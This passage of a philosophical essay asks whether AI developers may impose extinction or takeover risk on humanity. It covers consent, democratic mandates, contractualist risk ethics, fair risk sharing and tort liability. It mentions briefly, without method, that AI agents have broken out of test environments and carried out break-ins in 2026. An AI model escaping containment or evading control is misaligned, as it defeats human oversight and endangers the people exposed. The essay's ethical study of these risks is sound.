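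He doesn't say how large a majority must be to count as solid, or whether it includes children. Whether children are included matters a lot, because roughly 30% of people are under 18. If 60% of everyone alive had to agree and only adults could vote, about 86% of adults would have to say yes (0.6 ÷ 0.7). If 60% of adults were enough, the people who had agreed would make up only 42% of humanity.

A public campaign has made a similar demand. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced technology, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists among them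 Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) reports that more than 133,000 people had signed, and that the House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence in early 2026.

The signatories require both conditions, so a popular vote alone could not lift the ban. This avoids one weakness of relying only on consent, which is that an advertising campaign might persuade the public to approve something extremely dangerous. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, described the statement as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers think could cause extinction. But "buy-in" is vaguer than consent. People can buy into a decision after someone else has made it, and the signatories don't say whose support they would require or how to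 measure it.

Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues more directly that people should be asked. *Keep the Future Human* rests partly on the claim that AI systems are inherently unpredictable because they learn how to achieve goals without being told how. In a chapter called *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he compares building such a system to adding a more capable species to the Earth, and objects that a handful of private companies are racing to do it. When the statement appeared, he said, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes him as adding that the institute had asked, and that people found it unacceptable.

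The institute had polled Americans, who make up about 4% of humanity. Most respondents wanted superintelligence to wait until scientists agreed that it was safe, but someone who thinks the whole world should decide can't treat an American poll as the world's answer. Aguirre's complaint about the developers doesn't depend on the poll, because if they needed permission and never asked for it, they acted wrongly even if people would have said yes.

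In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres goes further and calls the companies' conduct tyranny. Torres objects that the heads of AI companies promise a flourishing democracy once superintelligence exists but give the public no say in whether to build it. In 2016 Altman told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a new governance board. His reason was that, in other people's place, he would wonder why OpenAI's founders got to decide what happened to him. The board never appeared. OpenAI's directors now include Altman, several current or former executives, a retired general and a computer scientist. Torres calls the promise a lie, although OpenAI might have meant it and then dropped it.

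Torres also claims, on weaker evidence, that the public would probably vote to end the development of more powerful AI. Torres cites surveys showing that many workers dislike AI and that Americans are more often worried than excited about its growing use, but people who are tired of AI-generated videos may still want AI to find new medicines. Still, whether the companies have acted tyrannically doesn't depend on how such a vote would go, because a ruler who never holds elections is a tyrant even if he would have won them.

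### Can a majority agree on behalf of everyone?

If 60% of the world voted for superintelligence, 3.2 billion people would not have agreed to it. The right discussed in the previous section belongs to each individual, and other people can't normally give it up for her. A woman's neighbours can't consent to her operation, however many of them vote for it. It would also be unacceptable for nine people to vote to force a tenth person to play Russian roulette.

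Yet governments routinely impose risks on people who voted against them, for example by building roads or airports. Objectors have reason to tolerate this because they can campaign to reverse the decision, they may win the next vote, and the courts protect them from the worst abuses. After extinction, there would be no next vote. Rost considers a superintelligence with a role in government and finds a similar problem even if nobody dies. A parliament can give power to a central bank because it can monitor the bank and take the power back. It might be unable to do either with an AI that understood the parliament much better than the parliament understood the AI.

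A vote to forbid superintelligence would also override a minority, including people who hope it will cure them. But a ban would deny them a possible benefit, whereas approval would expose opponents to a new danger. A ban can also be lifted later. So a majority has a better claim to stop the project than to approve it, though someone who will die without a cure may find this distinction unconvincing.

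The developers might reply that voters know too little to decide, much as Plato thought patients did. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls this reasoning the "expert/boss fallacy", because knowing more than other people doesn't give anyone the right to rule them. Voters' ignorance might be a reason to inform them or postpone the vote, but it doesn't transfer their authority to a company.

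There is also no world electorate. Häggström thinks regulation should begin in the United States, where the leading companies are, and continue through binding international agreements. An American election could give the companies an American mandate, but the farmer in Chad would have no vote in it. His government might sign an international agreement for him, but its signature would count for more if he could vote that government out. A worldwide referendum would give him a vote, but it would need the cooperation of governments that don't allow free elections.

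The policy analyst Dean Ball has a different worry about giving the world a say. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports Ball's objection that only a global organisation with practically unchecked power could enforce the ban in the Statement on Superintelligence. Such an organisation would replace one form of domination with another. Max Tegmark, a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour was much easier to regulate. Mowshowitz doesn't accept that an all-powerful organisation is the only alternative to letting companies build superintelligence as soon as they can. Governments already ban some dangerous technologies without such an organisation, but those bans may be easier to enforce.

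In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley worries about what majorities do to people with unusual values. He describes a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where the Muslims want to buy land for a mosque. If the town votes on every building project, voters will probably reject the mosque, because most of them think Islam is a false religion. Masley prefers a pluralist democracy, in which citizens control their government but can't force one vision of the good life on everyone. He sees the same danger in the claim that nobody wants AI, when about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots every day. He doesn't think half the population is entitled to abolish a product it hates if a quarter likes it.

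He makes an exception for existential risks. He thinks people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours own nuclear weapons, and he is willing to consider restrictions on AI that he would reject for an ordinary technology. So he and Häggström may agree that the public should have a say in superintelligence, even if they disagree about data centres or chatbots.

The exception is hard to apply because some of the Catholics in Masley's example believe that the mosque will send people to hell, which to them is a worse catastrophe than extinction. To keep them from using the exception, we need a rule about which fears may justify a ban. One possibility is John Rawls's principle, which Rost discusses, that those who use political power must be able to justify it with reasons accessible to all citizens. Anyone can inspect the evidence that AI agents have broken out of test environments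 and the arguments about whether this could lead to a catastrophe. But a doctrine about hell persuades only those who already accept the faith. The rule would therefore allow the Muslims to build their mosque, though it wouldn't settle how much evidence is enough to justify a ban.

### What developers have asked the public

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, now part of Google, spent years trying to bring in independent oversight. In an interview that Masley quotes, he recalls that it took two years to set up a Google ethics board with nine outside members. The members had no legal power to block a technology and depended on the company for information. Protests against one member, the conservative head of a think tank, led several others to resign, and the board collapsed within about a week. Suleyman concluded that people who want the world to have a say must learn to sit down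 with those they fundamentally disagree with, and he mentioned the Taliban. Masley says he isn't interested in what the Taliban think of chatbots, but would reconsider if AI came to run the whole of society.

Other companies have consulted more people. In 2023 Anthropic and a partner organisation collected principles for a model's behaviour from about 1,000 Americans. Landemore reports that in some areas a model trained on these principles gave less biased answers than the standard version. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. But a small internal team, with help from the model and a few outside experts, wrote the new principles for Claude that the company published in January 2026. OpenAI paid ten teams in 2023 to develop ways of collecting public input. Meta held online discussions about harassment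 in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries, followed by two smaller rounds about generative AI.

These exercises were mostly about how AI should behave or how people use it. A company can take the answers seriously without ever asking whether it may build a more dangerous model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, remembers colleagues saying "We need to sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most things humans can). Their reason was that people would otherwise be angry and stop them. They understood that the public might refuse, but saw refusal as something to prevent.

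Landemore, a political theorist who advised OpenAI's programme, wants a much larger consultation in three stages. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do, what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months. Participants would then discuss the draft online, with AI systems facilitating. If there was time, countries would hold citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear evidence and deliberate, along with referendums where possible. A global assembly, preferably convened by the United Nations, would decide the final text.

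A global assembly would give the farmer in Chad a better chance of being heard than an American election does, though not a very good one. If the organisers chose 1,000 members by lot from the whole world, two or three would come from Chad. The first stage would leave him out if he didn't use a chatbot. Landemore admits that the early draft would have limited legitimacy for this reason. She also cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which compared 25 AI models with surveys from 88 countries and found that some models were more secular or individualist than any society on Earth. A summary by such models might misrepresent what people had said.

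Landemore answers that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion without starting again. This is a fair defence of an imperfect first draft, as long as somebody can still correct it. If a company built a superintelligence on the basis of the first stage and lost control of it, the people left out might never get the chance to correct their exclusion.

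The finished constitution would have the same sort of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for ignoring. That might well improve how companies behave, but it would not give anyone the power that a patient has over her surgeon. The global assembly could authorise superintelligence, rather than just advise on it, only if its members were free to say no and the countries where the companies operate agreed beforehand to enforce the assembly's decision.

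## Could the risk be justified to each person who bears it?

Even without worldwide consent, a developer could argue that nobody has a good enough reason to object. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon built a moral theory, known as contractualism, around this kind of justification. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he held that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. This test depends on how strong each person's reasons for refusing are, not on whether they would refuse if asked, since a person can refuse unreasonably.

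Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, explains how Scanlon compares those reasons. A person may object to a principle only because of what it would do to them. They can't add other people's objections to their own or appeal to the total good in the world. It is unreasonable for them to reject a principle that burdens them if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Hansson doubted that cautious and bold people would reach the same agreement. Scanlon partly avoids this problem by counting only reasons that anyone in a given position would have, such as avoiding injury or keeping control of one's own body.

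In Scanlon's best-known example, a worker called Jones has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. To rescue him, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If we added up the viewers' annoyance, the total would outweigh Jones's agony once there were enough viewers, and we would have to leave him there until the match ended. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, because no viewer suffers anything close to what Jones suffers and nobody experiences the viewers' combined annoyance.

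So a contractualist developer can't justify endangering the farmer in Chad by pointing out that billions of people would each gain a little. She has to find someone who would lose more if she didn't go ahead than the farmer would lose if she did.

### One death in a million

It is not obvious how much a person loses by being put at risk. Suppose a government can vaccinate a million people against an illness that would otherwise keep each of them in bed for a week. The vaccine is certain to kill exactly one of them, and nobody can tell which.

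Ex ante contractualists judge the vaccine by each person's prospects beforehand, so they discount the harm of death by its probability. For someone with 40 years left to live, a one-in-a-million chance of death shortens life expectancy by about 21 minutes, which is much less bad than a week in bed. On this view, nobody can reasonably object to the vaccine, and everyone could object if the government withheld it.

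Ex post contractualists look at how people would actually fare. If the government uses the vaccine, somebody loses 40 years, whereas nobody loses more than a week if it doesn't. The million weeks of illness come to about 19,000 years, but contractualists can't add them up, just as they can't add up the annoyance of the football fans. The person who dies has by far the strongest complaint, so on this view the government must not vaccinate.

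Most of us would probably allow the vaccine. Johann Frick, Aaron James and Rahul Kumar all defend the ex ante view and argue that the ex post view forbids too much. It seems to rule out aviation and bridge building, for example, since both are certain to kill somebody eventually. James considers the reply that such activities also save lives, so people would have equally serious complaints if we gave them up. But this reply doesn't work for the vaccine, because the illness kills nobody.

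Frick's main argument begins with one child who needs a risky vaccine. A sensible guardian would accept the risk for her if the odds were good enough. Frick then adds a second child in the same position, and then a third. Giving the vaccine to one child takes nothing from the others, so it is hard to see why vaccinating should become wrong at the thousandth child or the millionth. An ex post contractualist must say that it does become wrong, because with that many children somebody will almost certainly die.

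Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, gives an example in which the ex post view has an even stranger implication. A chemical would save every Californian from losing a little finger, but would give each an independent one-in-40-million chance of death. The chance that it would kill at least one of California's 40 million people is 63%, which might be enough to rule it out. In Santa Barbara County, with about 450,000 people, the chance is only slightly over 1%, which might be acceptable. So each county could permissibly release the chemical, but the state government would wrong somebody by releasing it everywhere, even though every resident would face the same risk either way.

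### The labourers and the miners

The ex ante view has its own difficulties. Suikkanen retells a case by Sophia Reibetanz Moreau in which a hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine. Only you can remove it, but you are weak and would catch pneumonia. The explosion would be ten times as bad for its victim as pneumonia would be for you. Each labourer has only a 1% chance of hitting the mine, so each has an ex ante complaint a tenth as strong as yours, and on this view you may stay in bed. But if you learned which labourer was going to hit it, you would have to get up and remove it. Your duty would then depend on whether you know who the victim will be, which is hard to believe.

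Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view because it seemed to permit schemes that sacrifice a few people for everyone else. Suppose a government picks a small number of people by lot and forces them to undergo painful medical experiments. If the research is useful enough, the scheme improves everyone's prospects, as judged before the draw. Frick answers that officials must be able to justify each stage of a scheme when they carry it out, and they couldn't justify the experiments to the people forced to undergo them. The same requirement would apply to AI developers. If tests showed that a finished model was more dangerous than they expected, they would need a new justification for running it, even if starting the project had been in everyone's interest.

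The most serious objection to the ex ante contractualist view comes from a case that Frick himself describes. Gareth is trapped in a mine and will almost certainly die unless his employer spends all its available money on rescuing him. The employer could instead use the money to cut the other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. If there are a million other miners, this would save about 20,000 lives. But no single miner's two-percentage-point reduction is worth as much to him as the rescue is to Gareth, so the view requires the employer to save Gareth and let about 20,000 others die. Frick concedes that we should save the 20,000. He concludes that what we can justify to each person isn't the only thing that makes an act right, and that people's well-being matters as well.

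*On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that contractualists should give up the ex ante view and return to the ex post view. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view often can't explain why we owe the victims compensation.

Steuwer looks for a middle way by asking whether the victim's fate is already settled. Suppose our vaccine kills the one person in the million who has a rare gene. We don't know who she is, but the vaccine is certain to kill her. Steuwer calls such a person doomed and gives her complaint its full weight. If the vaccine instead kills through a random mutation that could happen in anyone, the victim is only luckless. Her complaint is tiny because she had the same excellent chance of surviving as everyone else. On this view, the government may use the second vaccine but not the first.

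This seems a strange thing for the ethics of vaccination to depend on. Steuwer defends it with a story about an Allied air base in the Second World War, where only one pilot in four survived. The commanders could have reduced deaths from three quarters of the pilots to half by loading half the planes with extra bombs instead of fuel for the return flight. They rejected the plan, and Steuwer thinks they were right, because sending a man on a one-way flight is worse than giving him a poor chance. The story may not be true, and plenty of people would prefer the plan that saved more pilots. But it helps explain why we might object more strongly to sacrificing a particular person, even one we can't identify.

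Suikkanen keeps the ex post view but adds a second kind of complaint, about the risk itself. A man who is shot in Russian roulette can object both to the danger and to being shot. So in the vaccine case, we should compare a complaint about dying and about the one-in-a-million risk of death with a complaint about a week's illness and about the certainty of getting it. Suikkanen argues that if we take complaints about risk seriously enough, the ex post view can permit vaccines like the one in Frick's example, without which every child would lose the use of a leg.

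This works much less well for a minor illness. Forty years is about 2,000 weeks, so the certainty of a week's illness would have to be about 2,000 times as objectionable as the illness itself. Suikkanen could reply that a principle covers many similar choices over a lifetime, but even with fifty such vaccines the factor would be about 40. He also shows that some way of weighting complaints about risk will produce whatever verdict we think is right. This protects the theory from counterexamples, but we then have to know the right verdict before we can choose the weights.

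### When everyone shares the same fate

The ex ante and ex post views disagree about the vaccine because a tiny risk to each person adds up to a certain death for somebody, but they don't disagree in this way about extinction. Steuwer shows this with the example of a gas that has a one-in-40-million chance of killing every Californian and otherwise harms nobody. Whoever ends up worst off was no more likely to die than anyone else, so looking at outcomes instead of individual prospects makes no difference. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* makes the same point about supervolcanoes, asteroids and rogue AI.

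If a superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone, each of us therefore has a complaint against a 10% chance of death on both views. This risk is 100,000 times the risk from the vaccine. For a woman with 40 years left, it reduces life expectancy by four years, while the vaccine reduces it by 21 minutes. Her children and everyone else she knows would die too, which gives her a stronger complaint than if she faced the same chance of dying alone. Cheaper goods or an easier way to do her taxes would not come close to answering that complaint.

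Steuwer's distinction between the luckless and the doomed makes little difference here. If training has already made the model hostile, everyone is doomed once somebody runs it, and if it hasn't, nobody is. In Steuwer's cases we know that someone is doomed, but here we know only that all eight billion people may be, so we would still have to discount their complaints by the chance that the model is safe.

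Contractualists have more trouble with small probabilities. Häggström's hypothetical AI model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, or 8,000 expected deaths. Each person's complaint is as weak as it was for the vaccine, so on either view a developer could justify the model if it spared everyone a week in bed. Yet the ex post view would forbid a medical chatbot that brought the same benefit but was certain to kill one user. It is hard to believe that the chatbot is worse. Steuwer concludes that ex post contractualists can't both discount uncertain harms and treat equal numbers of expected deaths equally.

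Curran describes a related problem. A volcano above a city of ten million people has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing them all. A government can either remove the danger or pay to treat Donald, who lives far away and will otherwise die. Removing the danger would prevent 5,000 expected deaths. But each resident has only a 0.05% chance of dying, whether we judge ex ante or ex post, so contractualists seem committed to treating Donald.

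Curran suggests that ex post contractualists could judge a whole programme of disaster prevention instead of one project. Over many cities and years, such a programme is likely to save somebody who would otherwise have died. If we may group precautions this way, it seems only fair to group dangers too. A developer could then no longer defend each AI release by pointing out how little it adds to anyone's risk. The grouping is somewhat arbitrary, though, and Curran admits that it would also allow a useless project to go ahead as part of a programme that is justified overall.

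Another remedy is to let complaints add up when they are close enough in strength to the strongest complaint on the other side. Steuwer accepts a version of this, and suggests that a 50% chance of death is close enough to certain death. We would still ignore the football fans, but the number of people facing extinction could matter. Whether a 10% chance is close enough is a matter of judgement, but a one-in-a-million chance is almost certainly not close enough.

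### Who could be compensated by a longer life?

The benefit most likely to answer a 10% chance of death is a much longer life. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone soon, *L* the number of years a person would otherwise have left, and *G* the number she would have if it succeeded. Her life expectancy goes up if

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *L*.

With a 10% risk and 40 years left, she gains if success would leave her with more than about 44 years to live. At 25% she would need about 53. A cure for ageing would easily be enough, and Bostrom's case for superintelligence rests largely on calculations like this. Even if success had a one-in-ten chance of giving her an extra 200 years, and otherwise changed nothing, her life expectancy would rise at either level of risk.

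But this reasoning doesn't justify the risk to a person who wouldn't get the treatment. If the farmer in Chad could never afford it, *G* equals *L* for him, and any risk makes him worse off.

The prospect of a much longer life also does little to justify the risk to people who can wait for it. Suppose another twenty years of research would cut the risk from 10% to 1%. A girl of five would then be 25 and could still have a very long life. Going ahead now would add nine percentage points to her chance of being killed, in return for medicine she probably won't need before then. A man of eighty would probably die before the research was finished, so the prospect of a longer life could justify the risk to him but not to her.

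We also can't assume that everyone should care only about the expected number of years. A father might turn down a chance of living for centuries to avoid a 10% risk that his children won't grow up. That preference is hardly eccentric, so Scanlon's exclusion of merely eccentric preferences wouldn't rule it out.

The old man also has a complaint if the developers wait, and it may be the strongest anyone has. If superintelligence would very probably save him, he loses more if they wait than the girl loses if they go ahead. Contractualists compare complaints one at a time, so his would outweigh hers even though billions of other people are in her position. Contractualism is meant to stop the many from sacrificing the few, but here it would let one dying man's complaint justify endangering everyone else.

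But he may not have such a strong complaint. If superintelligence would have only a 5% chance of curing him in time, he loses only that chance by waiting, and the girl's nine percentage points outweigh it.

A better answer works even if the cure is certain. Gareth and Donald need help, and the people who would go without it are already in danger from accidents or a volcano. The developers, by contrast, would create a new danger to the girl to help the old man. A doctor may not save one patient with a procedure that has a 9% chance of killing the healthy child in the next room. The old man has a strong claim to help, but not to help that imposes such a risk on the girl.

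### People who might never be born

Extinction would also prevent an enormous number of people from ever existing. Many people who worry about AI consider this the worst thing about extinction, but contractualists have difficulty counting it at all. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent people from being born, end civilisation and rational life, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two. Someone who never exists can't bear a burden, and the end of civilisation is not in itself a burden on any individual.

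An AI that killed eight billion people would still wrong every one of them. But on Finneron-Burns's view, it would be no worse in contractualist terms if it also prevented a trillion happy lives. If everyone freely decided to have no children, and nobody minded, humanity could apparently end without anyone being wronged.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to the assumption that possible people can't be harmed by never existing. If they can, extinction might wrong them too. But a couple who decided against having a child would then owe that child a justification. We could say the child's claim is weak and the couple's own wishes easily outweigh it. Contractualists can't add weak claims together, though, so a trillion possible people would have no stronger a case against the developers than one. Anyone who thinks the loss of the future makes extinction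 far worse than eight billion deaths needs another moral theory to explain why.

Later generations would have a clearer complaint about a permanent loss of human control. Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, argues that a policy that endangers future people's interests can wrong the people who later live under it. But the policy affects who is born. If an AI took over the world, people would meet different partners and have different children. A woman born a century later would not have existed without the takeover, so if her life was worth living, it is unclear how the developers made her worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

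Some contractualists answer that developers must justify themselves to whoever will be living then, whichever particular people those are. Katz accepts that we can ignore their identities when deciding what is permissible, but denies that this solves the problem. To show that the developers wronged this particular woman, he thinks, we would have to consider the reasons she actually has, and one of them may be that she is glad to be alive. The developers may therefore have acted wrongly without wronging her.

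Curran sets the non-identity problem aside and assumes that future people have the same kinds of complaints as we do. She argues that contractualists should still seldom put the far future ahead of people who need help now. We can hardly ever do more than slightly improve the prospects of someone who will live thousands of years from now, so that person has only a very weak claim on our help. This is a good reason for a contractualist to treat Donald instead of paying for research that has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a disaster in the distant future. But a developer can't use this argument if its model has a 10% chance of placing every later generation under the permanent control of an AI, because the developer would be greatly changing those people's prospects.

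## When are risks and benefits fairly shared?

The complaints so far concern what each person stands to lose. A complaint of unfairness instead compares people with one another, and extinction seems to give no grounds for one, since Sam Altman and the farmer in Chad would both die.

But a gamble can be unfair even if everyone stands to lose the same amount. Suppose a savings club has a hundred members, including the treasurer, who have each put in $1,000. The treasurer bets the whole $100,000 on a horse. If it loses, each member loses $1,000. If it wins, he will keep half the winnings and divide the rest among the others. They can complain that he stands to win 99 times as much as any of them. They can also complain that he gambled with $99,000 of their money without asking, when none of them has risked his. If the horse loses and he has no other savings, he can't pay them back.

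Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others. If he split the winnings equally, he would still be betting other people's money without asking. If every member took a turn at betting the pot, the risks would roughly balance out, but a member who hated gambling could still say she had never agreed to the betting.

AI development resembles the treasurer's bet. The law professor Gabriel Weil writes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that developers and their customers get most of the benefits of more capable AI, while most of the risk falls on third parties who have no choice. He is right about the risk even if everyone is equally likely to die. If 10,000 people build the leading models and the chance of extinction is 1%, the expected death toll is 80 million, and only 100 of those expected deaths are among the builders.

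Weil gives no figures for the benefits, and "customers" is a very large group now that a billion people use ChatGPT. It is even less clear who would gain from superintelligence. Bostrom, for example, thinks the old and the poor have the most to gain from building it quickly.

A fair share of the benefits needn't be an equal one. *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* (2017) attributes to Aaron James the view that it is enough to take reasonable precautions and make sure that each person exposed can expect to gain considerably more than she loses. The same article raises the problem that this test has to measure gains and losses from some starting point, which may itself be unjust. An AI that doubled the farmer's income might pass the test easily, partly because he had so little to begin with.

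### Risks that people impose on one another

A reciprocal risk is one that people impose on one another in roughly equal measure, as drivers do. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the American legal scholar George Fletcher used this idea to propose that accident victims have a right to compensation from whoever caused the accident if the risk that injured them was greater than, and different in kind from, any risk they imposed in return.

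Two planes flying in the same area endanger each other about equally, so if they collide, one pilot can claim damages only by showing that the other was careless. But if a plane falls on a house, the homeowner doesn't have to show carelessness, because houses don't endanger planes. Fletcher explains the law on animals in the same way. Most people have pets, children or friends who create some risk for the neighbours, so these risks offset one another. Hardly anyone keeps a wild animal, so the risk from one isn't offset.

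Fletcher contrasts his theory with one under which an activity's victims get nothing if it does society more good than harm. He discusses a 1910 case in which a captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock during a two-day storm, and the ship did $500 of damage to the dock. The court agreed that it would have been foolhardy to put to sea, but still made the shipping company pay. Fletcher thinks this was fair because the dock posed no comparable danger to the ship. If two ships had been tied to the same buoy and scraped against each other, neither owner would have owed the other anything.

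The principle behind this, which Fletcher models on John Rawls's theory of justice, is that everyone has a right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. We have to put up with the ordinary risks that we all create, but anyone harmed by an additional risk should be able to claim damages.

Rival AI developers are like the two pilots. Each exposes the others to a similar chance of catastrophe, so Anthropic would have little to complain about if OpenAI were equally careful. The farmer doesn't expose either company to a comparable risk. A woman who pays $20 a month for a chatbot helps fund the danger, but her contribution is tiny and she has no control over how the company spends it.

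Smaller AI risks may well become reciprocal. If nearly everyone used AI agents that occasionally damaged other people's files, we might come to see the damage much as we see ordinary traffic accidents. But very few people will ever train a frontier model. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing these models to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law already makes people pay for the harm these activities cause, even if they were careful.

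Fletcher excuses people who could not have known about a risk. In one case, noise from a company's blasting frightened mother minks on a nearby farm into killing 230 of their young. The company didn't have to pay because nobody could have been expected to foresee this. An AI developer who had signed a public warning about extinction could hardly use the same excuse.

Adam Slavny, in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, argues that Fletcher's principle has no convincing moral basis. He thinks it matters more whether either side could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from it. If a falling plane damages the houses of a frequent flyer and a man who never flies, Fletcher would treat them alike because neither endangers planes. But the frequent flyer has benefited from aviation, so his complaint seems somewhat weaker. Gregory Keating similarly argues in *Distributive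 and Corrective Justice* (2000) that accident law should give more weight to how fairly we divide the burdens and benefits of risky activities.

The farmer has a good complaint under both theories, since he doesn't endanger the developers, can't avoid the danger they create, and may gain little from AI. The theories disagree about people who use AI heavily and profit from it. Slavny's view would weaken their complaint, though not by much if the risk was extinction, because they couldn't have avoided that risk by giving up AI.

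### Must the losers be paid?

Fletcher doesn't think people exposed to an unfair risk can always have the activity banned. Society may need some people to bear more risk than others, and compensation then substitutes for equal security. This raises the question of whether we should compensate people for being at risk or only for being harmed.

Richard Endörfer's *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* compares two ways of compensating people for risk. In his example, ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury from falling debris. One of them, an Amish farmer called Jeb, loses his left arm. An airline could pay $500,000 to each injured person, which Endörfer assumes would fully make up for the harm. Or it could pay all ten million people 50 cents each in advance and give the injured nothing more.

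Both schemes are worth 50 cents to each person beforehand. If the airline raised the advance payment to a dollar, someone who cared only about expected value would prefer that scheme. Ex ante contractualists judge a risk by each person's prospects, so they can't explain why Jeb should get the $500,000. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell a man who has just lost an arm that the dollar he received in advance was his compensation.

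Defenders of the ex ante view could reply that we should help Jeb anyway, because he needs help. But if this means only driving him to hospital, he ends up much worse off than he needs to be. If it means benefiting him as much as the $500,000 would, then ex post contractualists, who look at how people actually fare, could allow air travel too. The ex ante view would then lose its main advantage, that it forbids less.

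In *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing*, Yunmeng Cai (2022) argues that nobody should impose such risks without guaranteeing compensation for the victims, and that everyone who benefits should share the cost. Airlines could do this by adding a small charge to each ticket. But compensation doesn't make every risk acceptable. Endörfer points out that it would still be wrong to fire a partly loaded revolver at a stranger's legs, even if you paid in full for any injury.

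He also accepts that nobody can compensate a person for their own death. If the debris were certain to kill somebody, he would stop the flights unless stopping them would do comparable harm to more people. He suggests that planes might have to avoid residential areas. This view is demanding, but it still allows ambulances to run red lights, because doing so saves more people than it kills.

Victims of extinction could only be paid in advance. Suppose we value each life at $500,000, the price of Jeb's arm, which is surely too low for a life. A developer would then owe each person 50 cents for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, or $4 billion for the whole world. For a 1% chance, it would owe each person $5,000, or $40 trillion in total. A rich company might be able to pay $4 billion, but no company could pay $40 trillion.

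Paying only in advance would be less callous when the risk is extinction than when it is an injury like Jeb's, because extinction would leave no survivors for the company to refuse to help. But the payment still wouldn't make up for the loss if extinction happened, and it wouldn't make the risk acceptable to a woman who thought her children's lives were not for sale.

### When nobody is left to sue

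Even in a disaster that left survivors, damages might not be worth much. A company with $100 billion can't pay more than $100 billion, whether it destroys a city or half the world. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages a court orders. Once the possible damages exceed everything the company has, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no further reason to be careful.

After extinction, there would be no victims left to bring a lawsuit, no courts and no insurers. If an AI took permanent control, the victims might survive, but a court couldn't enforce a judgment against a system more powerful than the state. Cristian Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that a government couldn't pay after an existential catastrophe either.

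Governments sometimes promise to cover losses too large for private insurers, as the United States has done for nuclear accidents. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) objects that state-backed compensation for harm from AI may be as unfair as the arrangement it replaces if taxpayers cover the losses while shareholders keep the profits. The state may end up paying even if it has promised nothing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) observes that no government can credibly threaten to leave the victims of a major disaster without help, so companies can take risks at the government's expense.

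It would be fairer for the industry to cover its own losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a non-profit insurer that the leading AI companies would own jointly and use to insure one another. The companies could also sell catastrophe bonds, which pass some of the losses to investors. The law could make the rest of the industry pay for harm that would bankrupt one company. These measures are close to what Cai wants, since the companies could pass part of the cost on to their customers. The measures could help survivors of a disaster if the financial system still worked afterwards, but they could not help anyone killed in an extinction.

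Weil would also make developers buy insurance. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes a talk in which he planned to propose insurance requirements that increase as models become more dangerous. This would encourage developers to prevent disasters that an insurer would have to pay for. But an insurer has no financial reason to charge for the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

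### Paying beforehand

Weil wants developers to pay for the risk of extinction in advance, since no court could make them pay afterward. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes that when an AI causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the court should add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked.

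These damages might have to be enormous. Our model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, so if we again value each life at $500,000, the expected loss is $4 billion. If the model has a 10% chance of causing a related accident that leads to a lawsuit, the punitive damages would have to be $40 billion for the developer to face the full expected cost. If the chance of such an accident is only one in a thousand, they would have to be $4 trillion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. Weil acknowledges that his proposal doesn't work for catastrophes that are unlikely to give any warning.

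The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 show that some kinds of warning do occur. But a court would still have to decide how much it could infer from such an incident about the chance of extinction. Trout doubts judges and juries could do this consistently, and suspects some companies would find good lawyers a better investment than safety. He also thinks damages of this kind might violate the constitutional right to due process.

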